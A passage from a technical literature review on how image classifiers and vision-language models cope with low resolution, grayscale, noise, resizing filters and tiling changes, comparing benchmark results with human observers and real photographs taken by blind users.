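The two scores rank some models differently at 16 pixels. The simple average puts CLIP's ViT-L/14 ahead of ViT-B/16, by 25.7 to 21.0, but the weighted score puts it behind, by 18.2 to 19.9. The weighted score also moves the smallest CLIP ResNet ahead of the largest, by 17.2 to 14.1. At 32 and 64 pixels, the larger model in each pair does better on both scores. The claim that larger models are more robust is therefore fairly secure down to 32 pixels, but at 16 it depends on which score is used.

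The heavy weight on EuroSAT makes the flaw in the correction worse. The ALBEF model that scored 17% at both sizes would get 66% × 1.0 / 4.52 = 14.7 points of weighted robustness from that one dataset. EVA-02-CLIP-B/16, one of the better models in the benchmark, gets 30.7 points from all fifteen datasets combined.

### Is it size or accuracy?

LR0.FM does not separate a model's size from its accuracy on full-size images. Kirupakaran (2026), in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, attempted this with 20 ImageNet classifiers from seven families, ranging from 3.5 to 88.6 million parameters. The measure is a "characteristic scale", the smallest fraction of the usual image size at which a network still keeps a set share of its accuracy. A lower value means more tolerance. The best-fitting line was

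S = 1.639 − 1.282 A,

where A is the accuracy on full-size images. A network with 70% accuracy would need images at about 74% of the usual size, and one with 80% accuracy at about 61%.

Accuracy alone explained 79% of the variation between the networks, and the logarithm of the parameter count alone explained 37%. Adding the parameter count to accuracy raised the share explained by only about 0.1 percentage points. Adding the network family raised it from 79% to 86%, but with 20 networks and six extra constants to fit, a gain that large easily arises by chance.

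Size could still matter through its effect on accuracy. If extra parameters make a network more accurate, and whatever makes it more accurate also makes it more tolerant, then holding accuracy fixed hides the effect of size. Kirupakaran notes more generally that the association does not identify a cause. The association does suggest that much of the size trend in LR0.FM could be an accuracy trend.

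Two details limit how far the result can be used. Kirupakaran describes the operation only as reducing the spatial scale of the input, which could mean a smaller array, a padded one or an enlarged thumbnail. The discussion of individual networks also seems to have a sign reversed. It lists Swin-T, a small transformer, as the most tolerant for its accuracy because its characteristic scale was 0.057 above the prediction, but the paper defines a higher scale as less tolerant.

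### 326 models on nine measures

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compares 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine measures, including accuracy, number of parameters, three kinds of robustness, and how much a model relies on the object instead of the background. The most relevant measure here is corruption robustness, a model's relative accuracy on ImageNet-C. That benchmark mixes pixelation with noise, fog and other corruptions, so the score is only loosely related to performance on low-resolution images.

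Their strongest evidence comes from groups matched as closely as the available models allow.

| Comparison | Corruption robustness |
|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, ImageNet → larger ImageNet-21k training set | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| Transformers, ImageNet → larger ImageNet-21k training set | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| Convolutional networks → transformers of similar size | 0.62 → 0.69 |
| Standard models → vision-language models | 0.62 → 0.60 |

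For the third row, Hesse and colleagues excluded convolutional networks from before 2020 and matched the models to within a million parameters. Both groups averaged 81% accuracy, so accuracy cannot explain the transformers' advantage. Hesse and colleagues still advise caution with this comparison, because they had less control over other differences between the groups. LR0.FM also found that CLIP's transformers were more robust than its ResNets.

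The two surveys agree less about training data. More data helped in both rows of the table, but the amount of data was a weak predictor in LR0.FM. This is probably because ImageNet-21k extends ImageNet with images of the same general kind, while the web datasets used to train vision-language models differ in source and filtering as well as size.

The survey also measured out-of-domain robustness, which combines relative accuracy on five datasets. Three of these consist of sketches, edge drawings and silhouettes, with little or no colour. Vision-language models averaged 1.00 and the matching standard models 0.56. Some of the datasets have far fewer than 1,000 classes and are easier in that respect, which could hide a loss in the vision-language models' accuracy. But the gap between the two groups fits CLIP's small loss on grey photographs in Burgert and colleagues' test.

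One result looks doubtful. Models trained with three modern recipes, A1, A2 and A3, had corruption robustness between 0.04 and 0.06, compared with 0.50 for standard training. That would mean models with about 80% accuracy on clean images reach only around 5% on corrupted ones. Hesse and colleagues suggest that long training overfits to clean photographs, but a fault in the evaluation seems at least as likely.

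They also combine the nine measures into one score, a weighted mean of how many standard deviations a model lies above or below the average on each. They set the weights by judgement, and users can change them. To check that the score does not depend on a particular set of models, they recomputed the averages from five random samples of 100 models. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.97. LR0.FM's tuned weights would need a similar test before anyone relied on them for new models.

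### Input size and noise in 1,174 models

The largest of these surveys, *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025), tested all 1,174 pretrained models in timm, a public software library, on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by a random amount. The noise was strong, with a standard deviation of 20% to 44% of the full brightness range. The survey ranked the models by accuracy with and without noise, and treated a higher rank with noise than without it as a sign of robustness.

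Many models in the library come in versions that differ only in input size or patch size. A selection shows the pattern.

| Vision transformer | Input size | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Relative accuracy | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 16-pixel patches | 224 | 75.5% | 40.3% | 53% | up 111 |
| Tiny, 16-pixel patches | 384 | 78.4% | 30.5% | 39% | down 157 |
| Base, 16-pixel patches | 224 | 79.2% | 62.2% | 79% | up 375 |
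| Base, 16-pixel patches | 384 | 81.1% | 60.2% | 74% | up 152 |
| Base, 32-pixel patches | 224 | 74.9% | 58.4% | 78% | up 506 |
| Large, 16-pixel patches | 224 | 85.8% | 76.6% | 89% | up 86 |
| Large, 16-pixel patches | 384 | 87.1% | 76.2% | 88% | down 2 |

Kim and colleagues list twelve pairs of models that differ in input size, ten at 224 and 384 pixels and two at 256 and 384. The model with the larger input was more accurate on clean images in all twelve pairs, but the one with the smaller input was more accurate on noisy images in nine. The smaller-input model also kept a larger share of its accuracy in every pair, although one pair was nearly tied. The finding that models with smaller inputs are more robust therefore does not depend on how robustness is scored.

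The noise result also agrees with LR0.FM, where the 336-pixel version of CLIP's ViT-L/14 kept less of its accuracy on shrunken images than the 224-pixel version. Shrinking removes fine detail and noise adds false detail, so both results could be explained if models trained on larger inputs rely more on fine detail. Neither survey tests this directly. Kim and colleagues explain the noise result differently. Shrinking an image with proper blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so going from 384 to 224 leaves only about a third of the noise energy in each pixel. This explanation works only if the noise is in the photograph before it is resized, and it doesn't explain the thumbnail result.

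Kim and colleagues' claim that larger patches make a transformer more robust is weaker. They base it on models with 32-pixel patches climbing further in rank. But in all seven of their pairs of models with 16- and 32-pixel patches, the model with smaller patches was more accurate on noisy images, and in six it also kept a larger share of its accuracy. The models with larger patches had more room to climb because they started near the bottom of the ranking (the base model was 1,075th). Like the plain ratio in LR0.FM, a change in rank can make a model that was poor to begin with look more robust than it is.

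To better isolate the effect of input size, Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five smaller datasets, using the same recipe at different input sizes. Smaller inputs again gave better accuracy under noise, so the effect doesn't come only from differences in how the timm models were built.

Kim and colleagues also examined why transformers from CLIP lost more accuracy under noise than transformers trained on labels. One difference is that CLIP's normalisation divides each colour channel by a standard deviation of about 0.26 to 0.28, whereas the label-trained models divide by 0.5, so the same noise is almost twice as strong when it reaches CLIP's first layer. OpenAI's CLIP model scored 70.2% on noisy test images when fine-tuned on the Oxford Pets photographs with CLIP's usual constants, and 77.3% when fine-tuned with 0.5 instead. The normalisation therefore accounts for part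 of the weakness, but probably not all of it, since a label-trained transformer of the same size scored 89.2% with the same constants.

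## Comparisons with human observers

Human performance provides an outside standard for image classifiers, which surveys rank only against one another. If people can name the object in a blurred photograph but a network cannot, the network has missed information that the photograph still contains. Most of the human data come from vision researchers in Tübingen, who have used much the same experimental protocol since 2017.

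### A glimpse and a mask

Burgert and colleagues took the core of their colour test from this protocol: a photograph for 200 milliseconds, noise for 200 milliseconds, then a choice among 16 categories. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) give the remaining details in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*. The viewer first looks at a small square for 300 milliseconds. The noise is pink, meaning a random pattern dominated by coarse blotches. The viewer then has 1.5 seconds to click on a category and has to guess when unsure. The picture is about 6.4 cm wide, viewed from 1.23 metres away.

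The networks in these studies process an image in a single pass. In the brain, later stages of processing also influence earlier ones through many feedback connections. The noise pattern, called a mask, interrupts much of this feedback, so the experiment compares a network with roughly the first pass of human vision.

The experimenters have changed how they convert a network's 1,000 labels to the 16 categories. In 2017 they took the category of the highest-scoring relevant label, in 2018 they added up the probabilities within each category, and in 2020 they averaged them. When a network is unsure, adding up the probabilities favours "dog", which covers more than a hundred labels. Network scores from different years are therefore not strictly comparable.

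### Small losses without colour, large ones with blur

In the 2017 colour experiment, three people each classified 1,280 photographs, half of them in grayscale. Three networks classified photographs from the same pool.

| Observer | Accuracy lost in grayscale (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 7.72 | 6.55 to 8.90 |
| VGG-16 | 3.79 | 2.97 to 4.62 |
| GoogLeNet | 2.90 | 2.04 to 3.76 |
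| Person 1 | 0.47 | −2.91 to 3.85 |
| Person 2 | 1.25 | −2.33 to 4.83 |
| Person 3 | 3.91 | 0.10 to 7.72 |

The networks lost 4.81 points on average and the people lost 1.88. The human average is imprecise because it comes from only three people, one of them an author of the study. Combining their intervals gives a range of about −0.2 to 4.0 points, which is clearly below AlexNet's loss but includes the losses of VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

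The networks also had an advantage because the photographs came from the ImageNet training set, on which they had been trained. People classified 88.5% of the colour photographs correctly, fewer than the networks did. They recognised 77.5% of the cats, for example, compared with 96.8% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that some photographs show small animals in the background, which are hard to identify in a glimpse. Burgert and colleagues' participants, who saw easier photographs, lost almost no accuracy in grayscale.

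*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to twelve kinds of degradation and 82,880 trials, with newer networks including ResNet-152. People and networks did about equally well on grayscale and false-colour images. People were slightly more robust to low contrast and much more robust to noise, rotation and blur. With a Gaussian blur of σ = 7 pixels, which removes about as much detail as shrinking the photograph to 12 to 14 pixels, people still named about half the objects correctly, compared with 6.25% by chance.

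As the images got worse, the networks' answers also became more lopsided. ResNet-152 labelled almost every very noisy photograph "bottle", while people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories. Networks trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion, but not on distortions in general.

### Measuring who errs where

Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on entirely different photographs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans*, therefore introduced error consistency, which measures whether two observers tend to be right and wrong on the same images. It uses Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement:

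κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

When two observers, such as a person and a network, classify the same images, c_obs is the share on which both are right or both are wrong. The share expected by chance is c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies.

| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
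| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They match on 60 + 10 = 70 of the 100 photographs, so c_obs is 0.70. Chance alone would give 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so error consistency is only (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.21.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret error consistency (κ) as a copying rate. For two equally accurate observers, a κ of 0.21 would result if one copied the other's responses 21% of the time and otherwise responded independently.

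When two observers' accuracies differ, κ cannot reach 1. In the example, the best possible match is 70 photographs that both get right and 20 that both get wrong, which gives κ = 0.74. If one observer makes no errors, κ is zero whatever the other does. Estimates of κ are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and accuracies of around 75%.

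In the 2020 study, sixteen ImageNet-trained networks agreed with one another more than people did. But the consistency between networks and people was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, which were two of the three sets of altered images.

### The 2021 benchmark

In the 2018 experiments, different people saw different photographs, so errors can't be compared image by image. For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues collected new data by having several people and every model classify the same images. The resulting benchmark, model-vs-human, covers 90 people, 85,120 trials, 17 sets of altered images and 52 models.

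The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the 17 test sets. Training set size mattered most. Standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did far better than those trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million. Training without labels or on adversarial examples helped little. CLIP may have had an advantage on some tests, since its 400 million web images probably included many grayscale ones.

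The models misclassified different images than people did. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images, was the most accurate model and clearly outperformed people overall, yet its error consistency with them was among the lowest. CLIP had the highest error consistency with people of any model, but people were much more consistent with one another.

Models were more accurate than people on twelve datasets, including the colour and grayscale set, but on these, better models did not make more human-like errors. On five others, including blur, people were more robust, and more accurate models made errors more like people's. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because the highest possible κ rises as a model's accuracy approaches that of people and falls as it moves further above it.

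Klein and colleagues later added confidence intervals to the benchmark by repeatedly resampling its data. People still agreed with each other more than models agreed with people, but the ranking of the models was less certain because every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours.

### Where models now match or beat people

Blur and noise are common in web images, so a model trained on billions of them may do well on blurred tests because it has seen many similar pictures. To avoid this, *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses six artificial distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from small pictures of similar colour or covering it with stickers. The study tested 58 models and 19 people, who classified the images in 11,400 trials.

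The best model beat the best person by a wide margin on stickers, overlaid geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark tiles. They were about level on the other three distortions, though people were ahead at the strongest setting of one. If anything, this comparison probably overstates how well people did, because each person judged an average of only 20 images in each of 30 conditions, and the best of several scores based on so few images is likely to be partly luck. Error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models.

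*Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) tested 14 vision-language models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on grayscale photographs at eight levels of blur. Seven of the models lost as much accuracy as people did, within a margin of about 20% to 25%. At a blur equivalent to 20/165 vision, Gemini named 61% of the objects, compared with 59% for people. Gemini scored 98% to 99% when it saw the clean photographs and only read a description of the blur, so the loss came from the image itself. The human figures are a rough standard because they come from only four people.

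On current evidence, the best models lose little accuracy on grayscale images and have caught up, or nearly caught up, with people on blurred ones. The gap reported in 2018 was measured on earlier networks trained only on ImageNet.

### How blurring the test images makes errors more human

In 2023, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos reported that Imagen, an image generator, made errors more like people's than any other model did when used as a classifier. Its error consistency with people was 0.31. A generator can classify a picture by testing which label best helps it to reconstruct the picture. Jaini and colleagues suggested that the reason for the human-like errors might be learning to generate images, or the noise added during that training. The result is also relevant to some theories of the brain, which hold that it too recognises objects with the help of an internal model that predicts what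 it will see.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation, which is that Imagen shrinks every input to 64 × 64 pixels and so removes fine detail. They tested this on OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large vision-language model with no generative training, by shrinking the benchmark's images to 64 pixels and restoring them to full size. In a separate test, they applied a Gaussian blur instead. They did not change the model's weights, and the human data came from people who had seen the images without this extra blur.

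The table also gives shape bias, measured on pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. It is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, unchanged images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
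| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 pixels and restored | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, Gaussian blur, σ = 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 73% |

Blurring closed 60% of the gap between the model's consistency with people and people's consistency with one another. Shrinking the images was enough on its own to make the model more consistent with people than Imagen. Consistency rose with stronger blur up to a point, then fell. Nearly all the other models tested, including ResNets and ordinary vision transformers, showed the same pattern. So generative training is not necessary to reach Imagen's level of consistency, although it may still contribute to Imagen's own.

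Wolff and colleagues' explanation is that people who see a picture for 200 milliseconds also miss its finest detail. Vision scientists describe this with the contrast sensitivity function, which gives the faintest contrast a person can detect for stripes of each width. The Gaussian blur that best fits this function at 200 milliseconds has a σ of about 2.5 pixels, which also gave the highest consistency. Using the function itself as the filter gave a consistency of 0.365.

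That last result is the most convincing, because the function comes from measurements of human vision made decades earlier. The experimenters chose the blur width of 2.5 using the same images they scored it on. The learned filter has 12,544 adjustable values fitted to fewer than 12,000 images, with none held back for testing, so its small lead may come from overfitting.

### The price in accuracy

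Blurring images lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average. Shrinking and restoring them lowered it by 3 points. Wolff and colleagues argue that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a model that is right where people are wrong cannot share their errors. They calculated that the highest consistency with people any model could reach on the benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. The highest possible consistency falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. A model's consistency with people can exceed the 0.43 between people because the model could copy the errors that most people share and leave out each person's individual errors.

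The average accuracies do not support the idea that blur helps only by bringing the model's accuracy down to the human level, since accuracies of 72% and 78% would still allow a κ of up to 0.84. However, the benchmark calculates κ separately for each strength of each distortion, and accuracies may differ much more there. Wolff and colleagues also tried the opposite filter, which removes coarse detail and keeps fine detail. It reduced accuracy drastically and gave low consistency, so making a model less accurate is not enough to make its errors human-like.

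The extra blur is a mistake for someone who wants correct labels, but it is useful to researchers who want a model that predicts which images a person will mislabel at a glance.

### What more time would change

The 200-millisecond limit makes claims about human robustness harder to interpret in either direction. It lowers people's accuracy only slightly on easy pictures. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, a 2014 study of ordinary object images, human accuracy after 100 milliseconds was 92% of accuracy after two seconds.

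People need more time to recognise objects in difficult pictures. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) reports that people recognised 69.8% of oddly posed objects after 40 milliseconds, 88.4% after 150 milliseconds and 98.9% with unlimited time. *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2017) reports that a masking image shown within 100 milliseconds of the picture disrupts the recognition of partly hidden objects.

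*What takes the brain so long* (2020) comes closest to testing people on low-resolution photographs. It used minimal images, which are fragments so small or coarse that people can only just recognise them. Recognition improved steadily as viewing time rose from 200 milliseconds to two seconds, and further with unlimited time. Masking reduced recognition most at 200 milliseconds, the exposure used in the Tübingen protocol.

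People in these experiments saw each image only briefly before a mask replaced it. The 2018 finding that people tolerate blur better than ImageNet-trained networks therefore probably underestimates the human advantage at the time. The 2021 finding that models had overtaken people likewise applies to people who had one brief look, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time. An archivist sorting faded photographs can look for as long as necessary, so the benchmark's human scores are too low a standard for that kind of work.

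Longer viewing would also change the results on error consistency, because people would see finer detail. The best blur for matching their errors would probably be weaker than 2.5 pixels. Wolff and colleagues did not test this because people would make too few errors for κ to be reliable and would move their eyes, so the task would involve reasoning as well as perception.

However, short exposure does not fully explain the models' success. Li and colleagues gave participants 2.5 seconds per image, more than twelve times the usual exposure, and the best models still matched or beat them.

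## Evidence from real photographs and working systems

Most of the results so far come from images that researchers degraded with software. As *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) explains, collections of naturally degraded photographs are expensive to build, so researchers often use synthetic ones instead. But simulated tests rarely cover pictures with several faults at once, such as a phone picture that is blurred, dark and badly framed, or pictures opened by a different program from the one that prepared the training images.

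### Photographs taken by blind people

*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) uses phone photographs that blind people sent to remote helpers to find out what was in front of them. Two earlier projects had published 39,189 of these pictures with five captions each. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari kept 15,567 photographs for which at least two captions named a suitable ImageNet class. Crowd workers, usually three per photograph, then checked the labels, and a label counted if two of them agreed.

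The VizWiz-Classification dataset has 8,900 photographs in 200 ImageNet classes. More than a third of the photographs have several labels, and a classifier's answer counts as correct if it matches any of them. Quality ratings for 7,147 of the photographs cover blur, darkness, excessive brightness, poor framing, rotation and obstruction. They don't cover low resolution or missing colour, so the dataset provides little direct evidence about either.

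One hundred ImageNet classifiers scored about 36 percentage points lower on these photographs than on ImageNet. The average loss was 41.9 points on photographs with a recorded flaw and 31.6 points on clean ones. About three quarters of the loss on flawed photographs probably comes from the objects and scenes themselves, since the loss on clean photographs was that large. The most accurate model, a transformer called VOLO, scored 87.0% on ImageNet, 59.7% on the clean photographs and 51.8% on the flawed ones.

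The 10-point difference between clean and flawed photographs probably understates the effect of image quality, because the two groups overlap. A photograph counted as clean if two of five annotators saw no flaw, and as flawed if two of them named the same flaw. The dataset lists 3,949 clean and 5,193 flawed photographs, but only 7,147 have ratings, so at least 1,995 are in both groups.

### Flaws that occur together

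The flawed photographs have an average of 1.6 recorded flaws each, so a classifier's loss on blurred photographs includes some of the effect of bad framing and bad light.

Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tried to separate the flaws statistically. They tested 25 versions of CLIP on VizWiz-Classification and on ORBIT, a set of 3,822 phone videos in which 67 blind or low-vision people filmed their own belongings. Accuracy was 15 points lower on average than on two collections of web photographs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

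p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), z = α + Σ_k β_k x_k,

where p is the probability of a correct answer and x_k is 1 if the image has flaw k and 0 if it does not. The fitted β_k gives the effect of one flaw with the others held constant. The table sets these effects, in percentage points, beside the raw losses of the 100 classifiers.

| Flaw | Rated photographs with it | Raw loss against clean photographs, 100 classifiers | Regression, CLIP on VizWiz | Regression, CLIP on ORBIT |
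|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 2,528 | 6.0 | 1 | 11 |
| Poor framing | 3,755 | 7.5 | some loss | a gain |
| Rotation | 1,112 | 14.6 | 8 | 9 |
| Obstruction | 169 | 17.5 | 14 | 9 |
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 | 8, both lighting flaws together | 23, both lighting flaws together |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 | as above | as above |

Blur seems to lower accuracy by 6 points in the raw comparison, 1 point in the regression on the same collection, and 11 points in the regression on ORBIT. Different models may explain some of the gap between the first two figures, since CLIP is not an ordinary ImageNet classifier. But the two regressions use the same models, and their estimates still differ by a factor of about eleven.

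Bad framing appeared to help CLIP on ORBIT because people were instructed to hold the phone close to the object and then move away. The early frames cut off part of the object but show the rest of it large. The regression could not correct for this because nobody had recorded distance. It also records only whether blur is present, not how strong it is, and treats frames as independent although many come from the same video, so the effects are less certain than their significance levels suggest.

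Resolution is even harder to isolate. A photo taken from too far away has few pixels on the object, more background and often more camera shake, and no flaw on the list describes that combination.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, used existing records to vary one attribute of real photographs at a time. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise clothing in photographs where the garments were of medium size. Its mean average precision, a score for images with several labels, was 77.6% on similar photographs, 73.0% when the garments were large and 39.4% when they were small. The large drop for small garments agrees with the results of tests that gave networks smaller inputs. But small garments have less detail as well as an unfamiliar size, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

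In the same study, a network trained on recent North American street photographs of shops had an error rate of 27.2%, compared with 28.6% on pictures from an older camera system and 56.7% on shops in France. The change of camera raised the error rate much less than the change in the buildings' appearance.

### Does simulated degradation predict real degradation?

Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari compared 90 of their models on VizWiz-Classification and on ImageNet-C, the benchmark of synthetic corruptions. Models that did better on synthetic blur generally did better on the blurred phone photographs, but a 10-point lead on synthetic blur corresponded to a lead of only about 4 points on the photographs. For all corruptions together, the corresponding lead was 5.6 points. Models built to resist corruption did no better than the general trend, while models with more training data scored 4.6 points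 above it. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari suspect that the methods for resisting corruption fit ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions too closely.

Hendrycks and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They searched Flickr for the names of 100 ImageNet classes plus the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs. Larger models, more training data, stronger augmentation and every other method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs.

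The two results are compatible if simulated blur is a good guide to real blur but a poor guide to photographs with many other problems. Flickr users have usually chosen and framed their subjects, so their photographs probably differ from ImageNet mainly in sharpness. The pictures by blind photographers also differ in framing, lighting and content. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to synthetic blur, brightness and saturation changes correlated better with robustness to new datasets than robustness to some other corruptions did. However, training on those changes did not make models significantly more robust to the new datasets.

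The ImageNet-ES dataset, from *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), contains 202,000 photographs of 2,000 existing images, taken with a real camera under controlled lighting and sensor settings. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the camera pointed at a monitor, and a later version used paper prints under six kinds of lighting. The settings covered three levels each of sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. This design separates the effects of light from those of exposure, which field data cannot do, but it does not include badly aimed phone photos.

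The best evidence on natively low-resolution pictures comes from face recognition. The survey *Face Recognition in Low Quality Images* (2018) describes a comparison in which larger faces shrunk by software were poor substitutes for faces filmed at a distance. *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018) found that shrinking web photographs of faces to the size of surveillance faces usually brought no benefit. It also found no consistent difference between surveillance faces narrower and wider than 20 pixels, because the result depended on the model and on other imaging conditions. Matching identities differs from naming objects, but a distant camera adds the same noise, compression and motion blur to the images in both tasks.

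None of these datasets was built from historical black-and-white photographs, so the grayscale losses reported earlier come from digitally converted images. Classifiers may perform differently on old prints, because much early film barely responded to red light. The red berry that the standard formula turns into grey level 81 would have come out nearly black on such film.

### The same file opened by different software

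Accuracy can also drop when software decodes or resizes the same photograph differently. A JPEG file stores an image as the strengths of wave patterns, which a decoder turns back into pixels. Some decoders use a faster approximation of this step, so two programs can produce slightly different pixels from one file. The program then resizes the image with an interpolation filter. Nearest-neighbour copies the closest pixel, bilinear blends 4 neighbours and bicubic blends 16.

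In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 networks, each with one of six resizing filters from the common libraries Pillow and OpenCV, and tested each network with all six. The table shows Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for four of the networks.

| Filter in training | Pillow bilinear | Pillow bicubic | Pillow nearest | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV bicubic | OpenCV nearest |
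|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6% | 76.5% | 72.2% | 75.3% | 74.1% | 72.1% |
| Pillow bicubic | 76.3% | 76.6% | 72.8% | 75.8% | 74.7% | 72.9% |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 76.7% | 76.4% | 75.2% |
| OpenCV nearest | 74.8% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 76.1% | 76.2% | 76.1% |

The network trained with Pillow's bilinear filter lost 4.5 points under OpenCV's nearest-neighbour filter and 1.2 points under OpenCV's bilinear filter. Pillow widens its bilinear and bicubic filters when it shrinks an image. OpenCV does not, so its versions let through some aliasing (false patterns). Networks trained on aliased images tolerated smoother ones fairly well, but networks trained on smoother images were much less tolerant of aliased ones.

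The choice of decoder mattered less. A network trained on Pillow-decoded images scored 76.4% with Pillow or OpenCV and 75.3% with FFmpeg, a video library. In another test by Wang and colleagues, each of 13 downloaded models scored nearly the same with these three decoders, varying by at most 0.04 points, and 0.7 to 2.0 points higher with DALI, NVIDIA's image-loading library. Wang and colleagues describe these models as trained with Pillow. That may be a mistake, because *SysNoise* (2023), a larger follow-up, reports the same accuracies for its four MobileNetV2 models, which were trained with DALI. If the downloaded models were also trained with DALI, that would explain why they scored highest with it.

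*SysNoise* tested more than 20 ImageNet classifiers with 4 decoders and 11 resize filters, along with several other differences between training and deployment. ResNet-50 lost 0.98 points of accuracy from a changed decoder and 0.75 from a changed filter on average, with a worst case of 1.69. It lost 1.24 points when a pooling layer rounded its grid size up instead of down. With all the differences combined, it lost 3.95 points and was less accurate than a ResNet-34 with none of them. A tiny network for microcontrollers lost 9.31 points from the worst filter alone.

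Converting images to the colour format used in video and back lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.09 points, but lowered the base-sized vision transformer's by 0.93 and a small Swin transformer's by 1.21. In this test, a slight change in colour affected transformers more than convolutional networks, although in Burgert and colleagues' test, removing colour altogether affected a vision transformer less than ResNet-50.

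A sharper filter can also lower accuracy. In *Increasing the Accuracy of a Neural Network Using Frequency Selective Mesh-to-Grid Resampling*, Spruck, Heimann and Kaup (2022) tested FSMR, which reconstructs each block of an image from a sum of waves. They trained networks from scratch on small datasets. On Caltech101, a ResNet-50 trained on bicubic images scored 90.6% on bicubic test images and 79.2% on FSMR ones. The accuracy of an EfficientNet trained on FSMR images fell from 84.7% to 62.2% when the test images were bilinear. Scores on bilinear and bicubic test images were usually within about two points of each other.

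On a flower dataset, a ResNet-50 trained on bilinearly resized images was 2.2 percentage points more accurate when the test images were resized with FSMR instead of bilinearly, but the test set had only 136 pictures, so the gain was three more correct classifications. FSMR looks more useful for damaged files. In *Jointly Resampling and Reconstructing Corrupted Images for Image Classification*, Heimann, Spruck and Kaup (2022) simulated the loss of parts of an image in transmission. Filling the gaps and resizing in one FSMR step raised the accuracy of one network, DenseNet121, by an average of 6.7 points.

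### One pixel and a different set of tiles

Many recent vision-language models cut a large image into tiles or vary the number of patches with its size. The number of tiles or patches changes in jumps, so one extra row of pixels can produce a different layout. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph for which a one-pixel change in height reduced the number of tiles from four to two. MiniCPM-V-4.5 correctly answered "24" to a question about the picture before the change, but answered "1" after it.

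To find out whether the layout was responsible, they compared two kinds of image pair. The images in every pair differed by one pixel in height or width, but only in some pairs did this change the layout. Their measure is

Δ = (share of answers that flip when the layout changes) − (share that flip when it does not),

where a flip is a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across seven models and four sets of questions, Δ averaged 5.6 points. It was 3.8 for ordinary photographs and 7.3 for scanned documents. Some of these estimates are rough, since two of the models had only 22 to 95 image pairs per question set.

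The pixels still differed slightly within each pair, so Lin and colleagues also kept the image fixed and forced the other layout. In four model families, this changed answers 3.6 to 7.9 percentage points more often than changing the pixel row with the layout held fixed. The layout therefore affects answers even when the pixels stay the same.

In 178 of 300 errors caused by the layout, the model could still read out the correct text when told what to read, so the information had often survived the change. In one model, LLaVA-NeXT, blocking access to the relevant part of the image changed 82% of answers under the good layout and only 38% under the bad one, after subtracting the effect of blocking other parts. The model apparently relied less on the relevant part under the bad layout, although it could still read the text there. The tests used questions about pictures and documents, and the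 effect on plain object labels may be smaller.

### Recoloured medical images

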